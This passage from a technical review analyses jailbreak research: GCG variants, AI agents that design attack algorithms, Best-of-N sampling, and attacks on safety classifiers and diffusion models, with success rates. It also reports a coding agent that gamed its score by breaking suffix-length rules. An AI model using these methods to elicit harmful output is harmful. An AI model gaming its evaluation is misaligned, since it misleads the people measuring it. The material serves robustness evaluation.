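This is why OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of steps, and OpenAI argues that needing a new jailbreak at each step would make the attacker's effort grow exponentially. That is correct if the attacker has to start over after a failure. With a 90% chance of success at each step, only about one attempt in 200 would get through 50 steps. If the attacker can retry a failed step, the effort grows only in proportion to the number of steps. A universal jailbreak avoids most of this effort in either case, until the developer fixes the weakness. The developer can't fix copies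 of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Using AI agents to design attacks

The cost of an attack also includes the work of designing its algorithm. *Claudini* (2026) tested whether AI agents could do that work. The researchers gave a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments) a library of 33 published attack methods and their results. In each round, the agent wrote a new method, ran it under a fixed compute budget and used the score to plan the next one. Each method was a program that, like GCG, uses the target's gradients to search for a suffix, so the agent didn't write the attack text itself.

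The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The attack had to make it approve a harmful request. The agent developed its methods on one request, with a budget of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per attack. The researchers then tested the methods on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per attack. A GPU that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would take about 50 minutes for each of these attacks.

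The best published method, a variant of GCG, succeeded on 47.5% of the 40 requests. The researchers ran the agent twice, without sharing findings between the runs, and the best methods from the two runs succeeded on 75% and 80%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each run's best method by its success rate on the same 40 requests. They picked the best published method the same way, but from fewer candidates. An appendix gives 40% for the first run's best method, which conflicts with the 75% in the main results.

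Testing on new requests was essential because the agent began to game its score late in the first run. It used longer suffixes than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random starting points and started each attack from the previous best suffix. Its score on the development request improved greatly, but its success on new requests did not.

In a second experiment, the agent had to make three small open models produce random sequences of ten tokens, which have no meaning to exploit, so a method can do well only by searching well. The researchers then used the resulting methods to attack Meta-SecAlign-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection. Each attack had to make the model output one particular word instead of answering the user's request. On 50 new test cases, with 10¹⁸ operations per attack, the agent's best method succeeded every time. The best published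 method succeeded 82% of the time, even after an automatic tuning program had tried 100 settings for each of 25 methods.

The algorithm transferred between models here, not the attack text, since the researchers ran a new white-box search on the 70B model for each case. They also fed the tokens straight into the model without checking that each suffix would survive conversion to text and back, so an attacker planting text on a web page might succeed less often.

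The agents' work was cheap. The researchers used ordinary subscriptions costing $20 to $200, and each run had five A100 GPUs. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 19 minutes per experiment, so 100 experiments would take about 32 hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the five GPUs would cost about $320. An attacker pays this only once, because they can use the finished algorithm on other models.

### What cheaper attack design changes

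The published methods and the agents' methods had the same compute budget for each attack, so compute can't explain the rise from 47.5% to as much as 80%. The safeguard model had looked hard to attack partly because nobody had yet designed a better search. An evaluator who used the 47.5% figure to measure the cost of an attack would have been measuring human design effort as well as compute, and the amount of that effort needed is falling.

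The agents still depended heavily on earlier human work. They mostly combined and tuned published methods, and *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the random-token task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. But an attacker can get published methods for free, so this dependence adds little to the cost of an attack.

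Expert hours may also become a less reliable measure. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can do the work that took an expert 7 hours, the defence takes less effort to break even though the model hasn't changed.

*Claudini* also provides evidence that gradients remain useful where they exist. In the random-token task, GCG had an average loss of 4.43 across five models, and the agents' best methods reached 1.85. Four published gradient-free methods had losses between 10.5 and 15.7 with the same compute. The task favoured gradients, though, because the researchers had removed features that some methods rely on in real attacks, such as feedback from a judge. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues, which used no gradients but was free to use meaningful wording,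 succeeded 96% of the time against a MetaSecAlign model.

All the models in *Claudini* generate text from left to right, so the agents had an exact gradient for the target phrase. The results don't show how well such agents would do against diffusion models or systems that call tools. But the design loop only needs a score to optimize, so an attacker could also use it to develop better gradient estimators or attacks that need no gradient.

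## Random sampling: whether the attack optimized the right quantity

A gradient-based attack can succeed in making GCG's agreeable opening phrase more likely and still fail, because the model's answers may not become more harmful. Some researchers have tested for this by running the same search with a different goal, and others by drawing more answers from each of the same prompts.

### How a likely opening can leave the harm unchanged

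Suppose a model opens with the target phrase with probability q. Let a be the chance of a harmful answer after that opening, and b the chance after any other opening. Then

P(harm) = q × a + (1 − q) × b

GCG raises q, the probability that the model's response begins with the target text. Let a be the chance of harm when the response begins that way, and b the chance when it doesn't. If a is 3% and b is 1%, raising q from 1% to 60% cuts GCG's loss from 4.6 to 0.5 but raises the overall chance of harm only from about 1% to 2.2%.

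The suffix can also lower a, because it stays in the model's context while the model writes the rest of the answer. Geisler and colleagues give an example with Google's Gemma 1.1 7B. GCG found a suffix that made the target phrase more than 60% likely, but the model then continued harmlessly, in a tone that almost mocked the request.

An attack can also make a model's answers more harmful without making the target phrase much more likely. Geisler and colleagues traced one attack on Llama 3 8B step by step. The model's most probable answer became harmful at step 17, when the target phrase had become only a little more likely. After that, the phrase became less likely again while randomly drawn answers became more harmful.

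### Keeping the search and changing the goal

The cleanest test is to change only GCG's target phrase. The AdvPrefix method picks opening phrases that suit the model under attack. GCG succeeded on 35% of requests to Llama 3 8B with the standard phrases and on 70% with AdvPrefix phrases. The search was already good enough to reach the higher rate, but the standard phrases were poor targets.

Geisler and colleagues' own attack drops the fixed goal. A judge, the HarmBench classifier based on Llama 2 13B, scores answers for harm, and the attack gets its gradient by applying the score-function estimator to the scored answers. At each step, it also uses these answers to rank 512 candidate prompts, favoring those that make the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

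They tested this on 200 HarmBench requests, with 500 steps and GCG's other settings unchanged. They based the final score only on the greedy answer, which a model produces by always picking the most probable token.

| Model | GCG with a fixed phrase | GCG with judged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
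| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

The attack did even better against circuit breakers when it started from a better example of a harmful answer. It succeeded on 48% of requests with AdvPrefix phrases as the examples, while plain GCG aimed at the same phrases succeeded on 14%. With answers from earlier successful attacks on the unprotected Llama 3, it succeeded on 50%, but only of the requests where those attacks had worked. A better phrase was therefore nearly enough on the unprotected Llama 3, but on the defended version most of the gain came from judging the model's actual answers.

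The extra judging makes each step slower. On an H100 GPU, a step of plain GCG took 1.3 seconds, while a step of the new attack took 2.6 to 13.2 seconds, depending on how long and how harmful the answers were. A full run of 500 steps would take about 22 minutes to two hours per request, compared with 11 minutes for GCG. But extra compute doesn't explain the improvement, because Geisler and colleagues also gave plain GCG 5,000 steps, and on Llama 3 their attack was still ahead at most running times.

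A better gradient also explains little of the improvement. The attack beat plain GCG by a large margin even when it proposed swaps at random and used the judged answers only to choose among them. GCG's original gradient worked surprisingly well too with the new way of choosing. Random swaps were still the worst of the three sources of candidates, so the gradient carried some information, but the larger fault in plain GCG was the score it used to choose among candidates.

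Random sampling by itself contributed little. Adding one randomly drawn answer to the fixed phrase left the success rate on Llama 3 roughly unchanged at 36%. The rate rose to 56% when the attack also kept the most likely harmful answer it had found so far, and to 73% when it included the greedy answer. Because the final test scored only the greedy answer, part of that last gain may come from matching the attack to the test.

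### Keeping the prompts and drawing more answers

An attacker who can ask repeatedly doesn't need harm to be the most probable outcome. If each answer to a prompt has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 200 is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

An evaluator who checks one greedy answer to that prompt would almost certainly record a failed attack. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They ran five attacks on the first 100 HarmBench requests: GCG, Geisler and colleagues' version of GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves hand-written prompts with a genetic algorithm) and BEAST (which extends a prompt with tokens sampled from the model). They saved the prompt from every step, sampled many answers to each at temperature 0.7, and had a judge score every answer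 from 0 to 1, counting scores above 0.5 as successes.

The four target models were Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, and a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, trained to resume refusing even after it starts to comply. All are small open models, so the size of the effect may differ on large commercial models.

Counting the best of many answers raises the success rate, so Beyer and colleagues compared attacks that used equal compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic operations of a computation. One step of GCG uses as much compute as generating about 92 answers of 256 tokens each. Generating 200 answers therefore takes about as much compute as two of GCG's 250 steps. In the standard set-up, which generates a single answer at the end, that answer uses less than 0.01% of the attack's compute.

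Moving compute from optimization to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total compute. The mix that matched the harm of the standard attacks with the least compute sampled 100 to 200 answers per request, and some attacks then needed only about a hundredth of the compute. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, GCG succeeded on 37% of requests after 250 steps and one answer, and on 46% after five steps and 50 answers, which took about a forty-fifth of the compute. These compute figures exclude judging the answers, though, and an attacker who samples 200 of them has to find the useful one.

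The table gives success rates for one answer and for 50 in Beyer and colleagues' main comparison.

| Model | GCG, 1 answer | GCG, 50 answers | GCG with judged answers, 1 answer | GCG with judged answers, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% | 37% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% | 37% | 68% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 6% | 37% | 12% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 12% | 4% | 13% |

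Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 against GCG when the evaluator draws one answer, but less safe when it draws 50. Gemma rarely gives a harmful answer on any one attempt, but it has a small chance of doing so on many requests. The judge's false positives accumulate as more answers are drawn, but they don't fully explain the gap between one answer and 50, which remained after Beyer and colleagues used human labels to correct for them.

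Judging answers during the search helped much less in Beyer and colleagues' tests than in Geisler and colleagues'. Against circuit breakers, it raised the single-answer rate from 3% to 4%, compared with 2% to 23% in the earlier tests. Beyer and colleagues used half as many steps, different requests and a different final judge, so the results don't contradict each other, but the 23% clearly depends on the set-up.

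### What the optimization changed

Beyer and colleagues also looked at how the harm scores changed as each attack progressed. The answers fell into roughly three groups: refusals, answers that complied but were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. GCG reduced refusals, but the harmful share of the remaining answers stayed about the same on every model except the deeply aligned Llama 2.

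The chance of harm can be written as a product:

P(harm) = P(no refusal) × P(harm, given no refusal)

GCG mostly raises the first factor, the chance that the model complies. If a fifth of a model's compliant answers to a request are harmful, then even with every refusal removed, a single answer has at most a 20% chance of being harmful. Ten answers would include at least one harmful one 89% of the time. This helps explain why sampling adds so much to GCG.

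This also complicates the idea that GCG simply optimizes the wrong objective. An objective that rewards harm directly ought to raise the second factor, but Geisler and colleagues' attack showed almost the same pattern as GCG. Beyer and colleagues suspected that this was because the attack and the final test used different judges. They reran the attack with the same judge in both, got similar results, and couldn't explain why. Perhaps the better objective mainly helps the attack prevent refusals.

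For most of the other attacks, optimization improved the prompts very little. Beyer and colleagues compared the prompt from each step with the first one, drawing the same number of answers from both. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR produced consistently better prompts. AutoDAN and BEAST each improved clearly on just one of the four models. PAIR normally tests one answer per step, so some of its apparent progress also comes from testing more answers.

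Repeating a plain request can therefore be a strong attack. When Beyer and colleagues sent plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, the success rate was 12% with one answer per request, 56% with 100 and 71% with 1,000. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% on Llama 2 7B with 50 answers per plain request, although many of the requests were not really harmful. Most of the 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison scored below 60% on the same model with about as many tries.

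Repeating a plain request isn't enough on better-defended models. The deeply aligned Llama 2 gave a harmful answer to only 9% of plain requests in 1,000 tries each, but to 37% in 50 tries each with GCG's suffixes. GCG's gradient was useful there, but a test that sampled only one answer per request with the suffixes would have measured 6% and missed most of the effect.

### Why an average success rate doesn't scale

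The calculation that turns 1% into 87% applies to one prompt with a fixed chance of success, not to the average over a set of requests. If a tenth of the requests have a 10% chance per answer and the rest have none, the average is also 1%, but sampling 200 answers to each request would succeed on only 10% of the requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect with temperature. On Llama 2 models, the average success rate of one answer stayed near 20% for most sampling settings, but the success rate over 49 answers rose with the temperature. A higher temperature lowered the chance of harm for many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others, so an attacker with 49 tries could succeed on more requests.

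Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this variation to predict success at large budgets from small ones. They assume that the success chances of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If R(n) is the success rate after n tries per request, the failure rate after a larger number N is then roughly

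1 − R(N) ≈ (1 − R(n)) × (n/N)^α

When many requests have a near-zero chance of success, the exponent α is small and extra tries raise the success rate slowly. For example, if an attack succeeds on 60% of requests after 100 tries and α is 0.3, it should succeed on about 80% after 1,000. In the paper's tests, predictions of the success rate after 1,000 tries, based on the first 100, were off by less than two percentage points on average. The ranking of attacks can also reverse as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did better with a single try, but another had overtaken it by 15 tries.

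Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the formula's exponent α drifts as the number of tries grows, so a fixed α would give wrong predictions over a long enough range. He also separates the number of different prompts from the number of answers to each, because the two aren't interchangeable. Suppose half of all variations of a request work 2% of the time and the other half never work. Sampling one answer to each of 100 variations gives at least one success 63% of the time, but sampling 100 answers to a single variation does so only 43% of the time, because the attacker has a 50% chance of picking a variation that never works.

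The attempts must also differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the differences can come only from randomness in the prompt or in the system under attack. An evaluator who sends the same prompt 200 times to a model that always picks the most probable token has made little more than one attempt.

### Best-of-N, an attack with no gradient

If many of these failures come from too few tries, an attack that just makes many random attempts should do well. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced such an attack. The attack randomly changes the letters and capitalization of a request, sends the result and repeats until the model gives a harmful answer or the budget runs out. It uses no gradient and doesn't learn from earlier attempts.

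Best-of-N tried up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 HarmBench requests. It succeeded on 89% of the requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 52% to Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers. People reviewed every answer that the automated judge had flagged. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet each request once, unchanged, succeeded on 0.6% of requests, while trying 100 variations of each succeeded on 41%. These models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

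The 52% can't be compared directly with GCG's 2% against circuit breakers, because Geisler and colleagues scored one answer to one optimized prompt, while Hughes and colleagues counted any success in 10,000 tries. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same compute and the same number of answers. Still, the 52% shows that ordinary text prompts could produce harmful answers for at least half of the requests, so an attacker with many tries could succeed far more often than GCG's 2%.

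Varying the prompt matters as well as the number of tries. With 500 tries on GPT-4o, Best-of-N succeeded on 56% of requests, 22 times the rate from repeating the unchanged request. When Hughes and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the model's choice of tokens, the success rate fell by only 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Turning off random sampling therefore doesn't protect a model from an attacker who can vary the prompt.

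The attack combines well with optimization. Prefixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompts with examples of compliance cut the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. The prefix alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests, so an evaluator who sampled one answer per request might have dismissed it.

### When the attacker has only one try

Testing a single greedy answer overstates a model's robustness against attackers who can ask repeatedly, but it is a much fairer test for an attacker who gets one try. Across all of Beyer and colleagues' experiments, 16.4% of greedy answers and 14.1% of single random answers were harmful, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

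Many attackers can make only a few attempts, for example because they risk an account ban or because they hide instructions in an email that an agent may read only once. If a prompt works 1% of the time, an attacker has a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, compared with 87% in 200.

A high success rate over many tries reveals little about these cases. Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had worked once and sent each one 100 more times at a temperature of 1. The prompts worked 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the first success had often been partly luck.

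The best objective for an attack can also depend on how many answers are sampled. Beyer and colleagues tested a version of GCG that makes the first word of the answer as unpredictable as possible, instead of optimizing for a target phrase. On Llama 3.1 8B, after 250 steps, it succeeded on 29% of requests with one answer, compared with 37% for the usual objective. With 50 answers, it succeeded on 84%, compared with 79%. An unpredictable first word gives more requests some chance of a harmful answer, but doesn't make one likely on any single try.

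For a single request, a prompt with a higher chance of producing a harmful answer is better however many tries the attacker has, but how much the improvement helps depends on the number of tries. Raising the chance per try from 1% to 50% raises the chance of at least one harmful answer from 87% to almost 100% for an attacker with 200 tries, and from 1% to 50% for an attacker with one. An attacker with a private copy of the model can draw as many answers as needed to find a reliable prompt, then use it once. Geisler and colleagues' results are better evidence about this attacker than Best-of-N's are, because Geisler and colleagues scored one answer to each finished prompt. On Llama 3 8B, that answer was harmful for 73% of requests, compared with 35% for plain GCG.

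## Diffusion language models: an uninformative gradient or a poor estimate of it

In a gradient-based attack on a diffusion language model, the loss is an average over many ways of masking the reply, so in practice each step of the search follows an estimate of the gradient. If the attack fails despite having the right objective, the true gradient may be uninformative, meaning that computing it exactly wouldn't lead to better prompts. Or the true gradient may be useful but the estimate poor, in which case an attacker with more compute could succeed where the evaluator failed.

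### A comparison of two pairs of models

In July 2026, Yadav and colleagues compared two diffusion models with left-to-right models of about the same size: LLaDA-8B with Llama 3 8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. To make the models answer trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset wrongly, they searched for a suffix of 4 or 8 tokens that made the correct answer less likely. The search ran for 50 steps, using ordinary GCG on the left-to-right models and a version adapted to the diffusion loss on the diffusion models. They report a sample of 50 questions. The accuracies without a suffix come from a separate test on 200 questions.

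| Model | Type | Accuracy without a suffix | Largest change with a suffix | Average size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Left-to-right | 54.5% | −44 points | 427 |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 18.5% | +2 points | 2,100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Left-to-right | 40.0% | −25 points | 1,627 |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 22.0% | −5 points | 1,472 |

The diffusion models' gradients were not small, so vanishing gradients don't explain why the attack failed. On Llama and Qwen the loss rose steadily during the search, as the attacker wanted, while on LLaDA and Dream it swung up and down. Yadav and colleagues infer that the gradient's direction varies greatly with which tokens are masked, and that the loss surface is too jagged for GCG. They describe the models' resistance to the attack as a by-product of training on random masks.

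Their security claim is narrower than this explanation. It covers only resistance to short gradient-based suffixes at this budget, and they note that they did not test larger budgets or attacks designed for diffusion models.

### What one random mask does to the estimate

At each step, the search drew one masking rate t between 0 and 1 and one random mask, and computed the gradient from those alone. The correct answers to trivia questions are short, which makes the effect of this choice easy to work out. If the answer has L tokens, the chance that the mask hides none of them is

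∫₀¹ (1 − t)^L dt = 1/(L + 1)

Each draw is equally likely to hide any number of the answer's tokens, from none to all. With a three-token answer, a quarter of the draws hide nothing, so the loss and the gradient are both zero unless the code draws again. In half of the draws, the model sees one or two tokens of the correct answer and only has to fill in the rest. It sees a fully masked answer, as it does at the start of real generation, in only the remaining quarter.

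The loss adds up a term for every masked token, so it also depends heavily on how many tokens the random draw masks. Suppose the answer has four tokens and each adds 2 to the loss when masked. The loss is then 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 2.8. If the published curves show the loss from a single random mask, they would swing widely even if the suffix never changed.

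The size of the gradients is also weak evidence, because noise adds to the length of an estimate. If the noise is ten times as long as the true gradient, a single estimate will be about ten times too long and point in an almost random direction. An attacker would therefore see large gradients in inconsistent directions whether or not the true gradient was useful.

Averaging over more masks would reduce this noise, as averaging over more runs did in the attacks on image purifiers. Those attacks differentiated the purifier's actual steps, so more runs brought them closer to the right gradient. But with LLaDA, more masks would only give a better estimate of the training loss, which is an average over random masks. When LLaDA generates an answer, it works through blocks of 32 tokens and keeps the tokens it predicts with the most confidence, so the masks aren't random. A suffix could therefore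 raise the training loss without changing the finished answer.

### How much accuracy there was to lose

The diffusion models did badly on TriviaQA even without an attack. Yadav and colleagues looked for the shortest suffix that lowered accuracy by at least 20%. If that means 20 percentage points, as their figures suggest, LLaDA could not have reached the threshold, because its accuracy started at 18.5%. Dream could have reached it only by getting nearly every question wrong.

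This floor doesn't explain the whole result. Llama 3 lost about four fifths of its correct answers. LLaDA normally gets roughly nine of the 50 questions right, so a similar loss would have been about seven questions, or 15 points. Instead, its accuracy rose by the equivalent of one question.

The result for Dream is weaker. Dream lost about a quarter of its correct answers, compared with about 60% for Qwen, and the sample may have been very small. In a sample of 50, each question is worth 2 points, and neither 5 nor 25 is a multiple of 2. Both would fit a sample of 20, which the study used for Dream in another experiment. In that case, Dream normally gets about four questions right and lost one of them.

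LLaDA's answers weren't especially hard to disturb in other ways. Random typing errors and word changes lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 18.5% to 12.8% on average. Unlike a suffix, though, these changes can damage the question itself.

The test is also only indirect evidence about safety. A suffix can cause a wrong answer just by distracting the model, but to cause a harmful answer it has to overcome the model's training to refuse and still leave the model able to give a useful reply. Success or failure at one therefore doesn't imply the same result at the other.

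### Whether more samples make the loss steadier

Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, did try to get harmful answers from a model, the base version of LLaDA, which has no instruction tuning. They used 50 requests that it had not answered harmfully when asked directly. One attack optimized a 20-token suffix from a random start, and another started from a suffix optimized on a left-to-right Qwen model. Both mostly failed, and the model often produced repetitive or meaningless text. A third attack changed a few tokens in the request itself and worked much better, although such edits can also change what the request asks for.

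The searches were small. The search that began from a random start ran for 60 steps with 32 candidates per step, so it tried about 1,900 suffixes, compared with 256,000 in the original GCG runs.

The loss also poorly predicted which prompts worked. Neyroud and Corley list ten versions of one request, and the only one that produced harmful content had the third highest loss, 31.26. The version with the lowest loss, 24.63, led to a refusal, so a search that kept the lowest loss would have discarded the only one that worked. This is a single example, but they describe the mismatch as common in their successful attacks.

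In the same list, the loss jumped from 24.63 to 117.47 and back to 27.18. The version that scored 117.47 made the model write a list of options instead of an answer or a refusal, so the jump probably reflects a real change in the model's behaviour. This supports the idea that the loss surface is jagged.

Neyroud and Corley also varied the number of random masks used to estimate the loss. LLaDA's developers recommend 128, but using fewer did not make the loss more volatile. Cutting the number from 128 to 16, for example, would multiply the sampling error by about 2.8, so the loss should have become noticeably more volatile if sampling error caused most of the volatility. This counts against sampling error as the full explanation, although the paper gives no figures for the comparison.

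Even so, sampling error could still have misled the search. Suppose the true loss varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20, and the error from a single draw has a standard deviation of 10. The measured losses would then have a standard deviation of 20.0 with 128 draws, 20.2 with 16 and 22.4 with one. That difference is hard to notice, but the search has to choose between similar candidates. If two candidates' true losses differ by 1 and their errors are independent, it would pick the better one 79% of the time with 128 draws, 61% with 16 and 53% with one.

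Neyroud and Corley's observation is also about the loss, not the gradient, and it doesn't show what happens with a single mask. Their results suggest that the attack would have had trouble even with an exact loss, but they don't show that the one-mask estimate used by Yadav and colleagues was good enough.

### GCG's success rates on diffusion models

GCG sometimes works on diffusion models. Xie and colleagues adapted it to the instruction-following version of LLaDA and tested it on 100 harmful requests. The attack succeeded 33% of the time when the target was an agreeable phrase at the start of the reply, but only 2% of the time when the target was a phrase such as "The next step is" at the thirtieth token. With the later target, the loss stayed high throughout.

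Noise in the estimate is unlikely to explain such a large gap between two targets on the same model. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to the order in which LLaDA fills in its replies, which turned out to be close to left to right. A phrase in the middle then has to fit the text that the model has already written. If this is right, how much a gradient helps depends on which part of the reply the attacker targets.

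The easier target may not be the more harmful one. When Xie and colleagues inserted phrases into the reply, an agreeable opening often led to a short answer that soon turned into a refusal, while a phrase in the middle returned the model to the harmful request. They treat GCG as an upper limit on an attacker's control over particular positions because it uses the gradient, which assumes that the gradient is good. GCG clearly isn't an upper limit on harm, since eight black-box attacks succeeded on about 65% to 80% of requests to the same model, according to the researchers' own judge.

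In *The Devil Behind the Mask*, Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025) compared GCG with several other attacks, including DIJA, which they designed for diffusion models. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, measured with the benchmark's trained classifier. MMaDA is a diffusion model that handles both images and text.

| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 17.7% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 29.0% |
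| GCG | 24.3% | 28.3% | 6.7% | 19.3% |
| PAIR | 43.6% | 41.4% | 1.5% | 40.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 34.2% | 38.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| DIJA | 55.5% | 56.8% | 57.5% | 46.8% |

GCG succeeded more often than plain requests on three of the four models but less often on MMaDA. The paper's description of GCG doesn't explain how the researchers adapted it to the diffusion loss, so it is hard to tell how good their gradient was. On JailbreakBench, GCG succeeded on 15% of requests to LLaDA-1.5, close to the 16% that He and colleagues measured. But plain requests succeeded 1% of the time in this test, compared with 10% in theirs, so the suffixes appear to have had more effect here.

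DIJA uses no gradient and needs hardly any optimization. It gives the model a partly written reply with gaps, which the model fills in to fit the surrounding text. With a fixed template instead of prompts written by a language model, it still succeeded on 54.8% of requests to LLaDA. Harmful text is therefore easy to elicit with a partly written reply, but this doesn't show that effective suffixes exist.

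Most users of a hosted model can't edit the reply, though. Among the attacks that control only the prompt, PAIR did much better than GCG on both LLaDA models, but none of them reached 7% on Dream.

Some published GCG results on diffusion models aren't evidence about those models' gradients, because the attack didn't use them. In the *DiffuGuard* study, Li and colleagues optimized the suffixes on Llama 3 8B and then tried them on diffusion models, because they knew of no work that had successfully applied GCG to such models. GCG scored 0% on LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, and 27.4% on MMaDA. The zeros show that these suffixes didn't transfer. An evaluator who took the zeros as results of a white-box attack would greatly overstate the models' robustness.

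### Gradients that need no random masks

Li and colleagues also ran GCG directly on diffusion models, with a different objective. Their defence compares the model's internal state at the first denoising step with its state for the plain harmful request, and flags the prompt if the two are too far apart. The attack started with prompts designed for diffusion models and used GCG to reduce this distance. Because the first step always starts from the same masked text, the attacker has no random masks to average over.

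With this objective, the success rate against the defence rose from 24.4% to 44.4% on LLaDA and from 37.3% to 66.0% on Dream. The gradient seems to have been useful, although the test had no comparison with random suffixes. Without the defence, the same optimization slightly lowered the success rate, so it helped the prompts get past the detector but didn't make the replies more harmful. A black-box search with the same objective did better, reaching 65.6% on LLaDA and 84.6% on Dream.

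In a September 2026 study, Bach and colleagues divide the total probability of refusal words by that of compliance words. A randomly chosen harmful request had a higher ratio than a randomly chosen harmless one 86% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Computing the ratio takes one pass through the network and no random masks, so an evaluator could compute its exact gradient and test whether following it works better than following the gradient of the estimated diffusion loss. The ratio is still only a surrogate objective, because harmless requests also have low ratios, so a low ratio doesn't guarantee a harmful reply. Bach and colleagues say that attacks such as GCG don't carry over to diffusion models without new work.

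Differentiating through the whole denoising process doesn't necessarily help either. *Re-Mask and Redirect* (Singh, 2026) made the process differentiable with Gumbel-softmax and added the resulting gradient to an attack on LLaDA. This lowered the attack's success rate from 76.1% to 41.5%, though the test covered only one way of using the gradient.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these studies separates a bad gradient from a bad estimate of a good one. To do so, an evaluator could first measure the gradient itself. Take a fixed suffix, compute one average gradient from n random masks and another from n different masks, and compare their directions. If the noise in a single draw is r times as long as the true gradient, the cosine of the angle between the two averages should be about

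1 / (1 + r²/n)

With r = 10, this is 0.01 for one mask, 0.50 for 100 and 0.91 for 1,000. If the agreement grows in this way, a consistent gradient exists and can be found with enough masks. If the two averages still disagree after many thousands of masks, the gradient is too weak to be useful in practice.

For short answers, the evaluator doesn't need to sample at all. An answer of L tokens can be masked in only 2^L − 1 ways that hide at least one token, and a mask that hides k particular tokens has probability

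k! (L − k)! / (L + 1)!

LLaDA's predictions depend only on which tokens are masked, so the exact gradient for a four-token answer takes 15 passes, one for each possible set of masked answer tokens, weighted by these probabilities. If the target is only the answer, repeating Yadav and colleagues' experiment without sampling noise would take about 15 times the compute per gradient.

A consistent gradient may still be a poor guide to which tokens to swap, so the second part of the experiment runs the whole attack with different numbers of masks, such as 1, 16 and 256, spread over many masking rates. Every candidate in a step should be scored on the same masks, so that none scores better just because its masks were easier. The evaluator should then score the final suffix by letting the model generate normally and judging the output.

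Each run also needs a control that swaps tokens at random. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) includes such a control in tests on text classifiers. The control uses ten adversarial tokens, as GCG does, but draws all of them at random at every step and keeps the best set found. For diffusion models, a closer control would change one token at a time and test as many candidates as GCG does, so that it differs from GCG only in not using the gradient to shortlist tokens.

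The results with many masks would point to different explanations:

| Result with many masks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| GCG beats random swaps, but did not with one mask | The original estimate was too noisy |
| GCG and random swaps both succeed, about equally often | The loss is useful, but its gradient adds little |
| The loss improves, but the model's answers don't change | The loss is a poor substitute for the real goal |
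| Neither search improves the loss | Good suffixes are rare, or both searches are too weak |

Testing random suffixes would also help explain Yadav and colleagues' results. The suffixes they optimized on diffusion models lowered the accuracy of the left-to-right models by 12 to 15 points. If random suffixes of the same length lower accuracy less, the diffusion gradient must have contained some useful information. If they lower it as much, the search may have found nothing useful.

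The evaluator could also test the noise explanation by attacking Llama 3 with a noisy loss, one that counts only a random subset of the target's tokens at each step. If GCG then fails on Llama 3 too, noise alone would be enough to explain a failure like the one on LLaDA.

Target phrases for harmful requests are usually too long to try every mask, and averaging over masks takes a lot of compute. A search with 50 steps, 64 candidates per step and 256 masks per candidate takes about 819,000 passes through the model for each request. In Yadav and colleagues' set-up, LLaDA needs 128 passes to write an answer, so the same number of passes would produce about 6,400 answers. The comparison should therefore include an attack that uses the same compute to generate answers and judge them directly.

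## Tool-using agents: what happens when the attacker drops the gradient

Researchers have attacked agents using the same search with and without its gradient, a control experiment that is missing for diffusion models. They have also compared gradient-based attacks with attacks that use only the agent's responses. The evidence is still thin. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 37 papers that present attacks, of which 14 used optimization and only six used gradients.

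### Gradient search and tree search against the same agent

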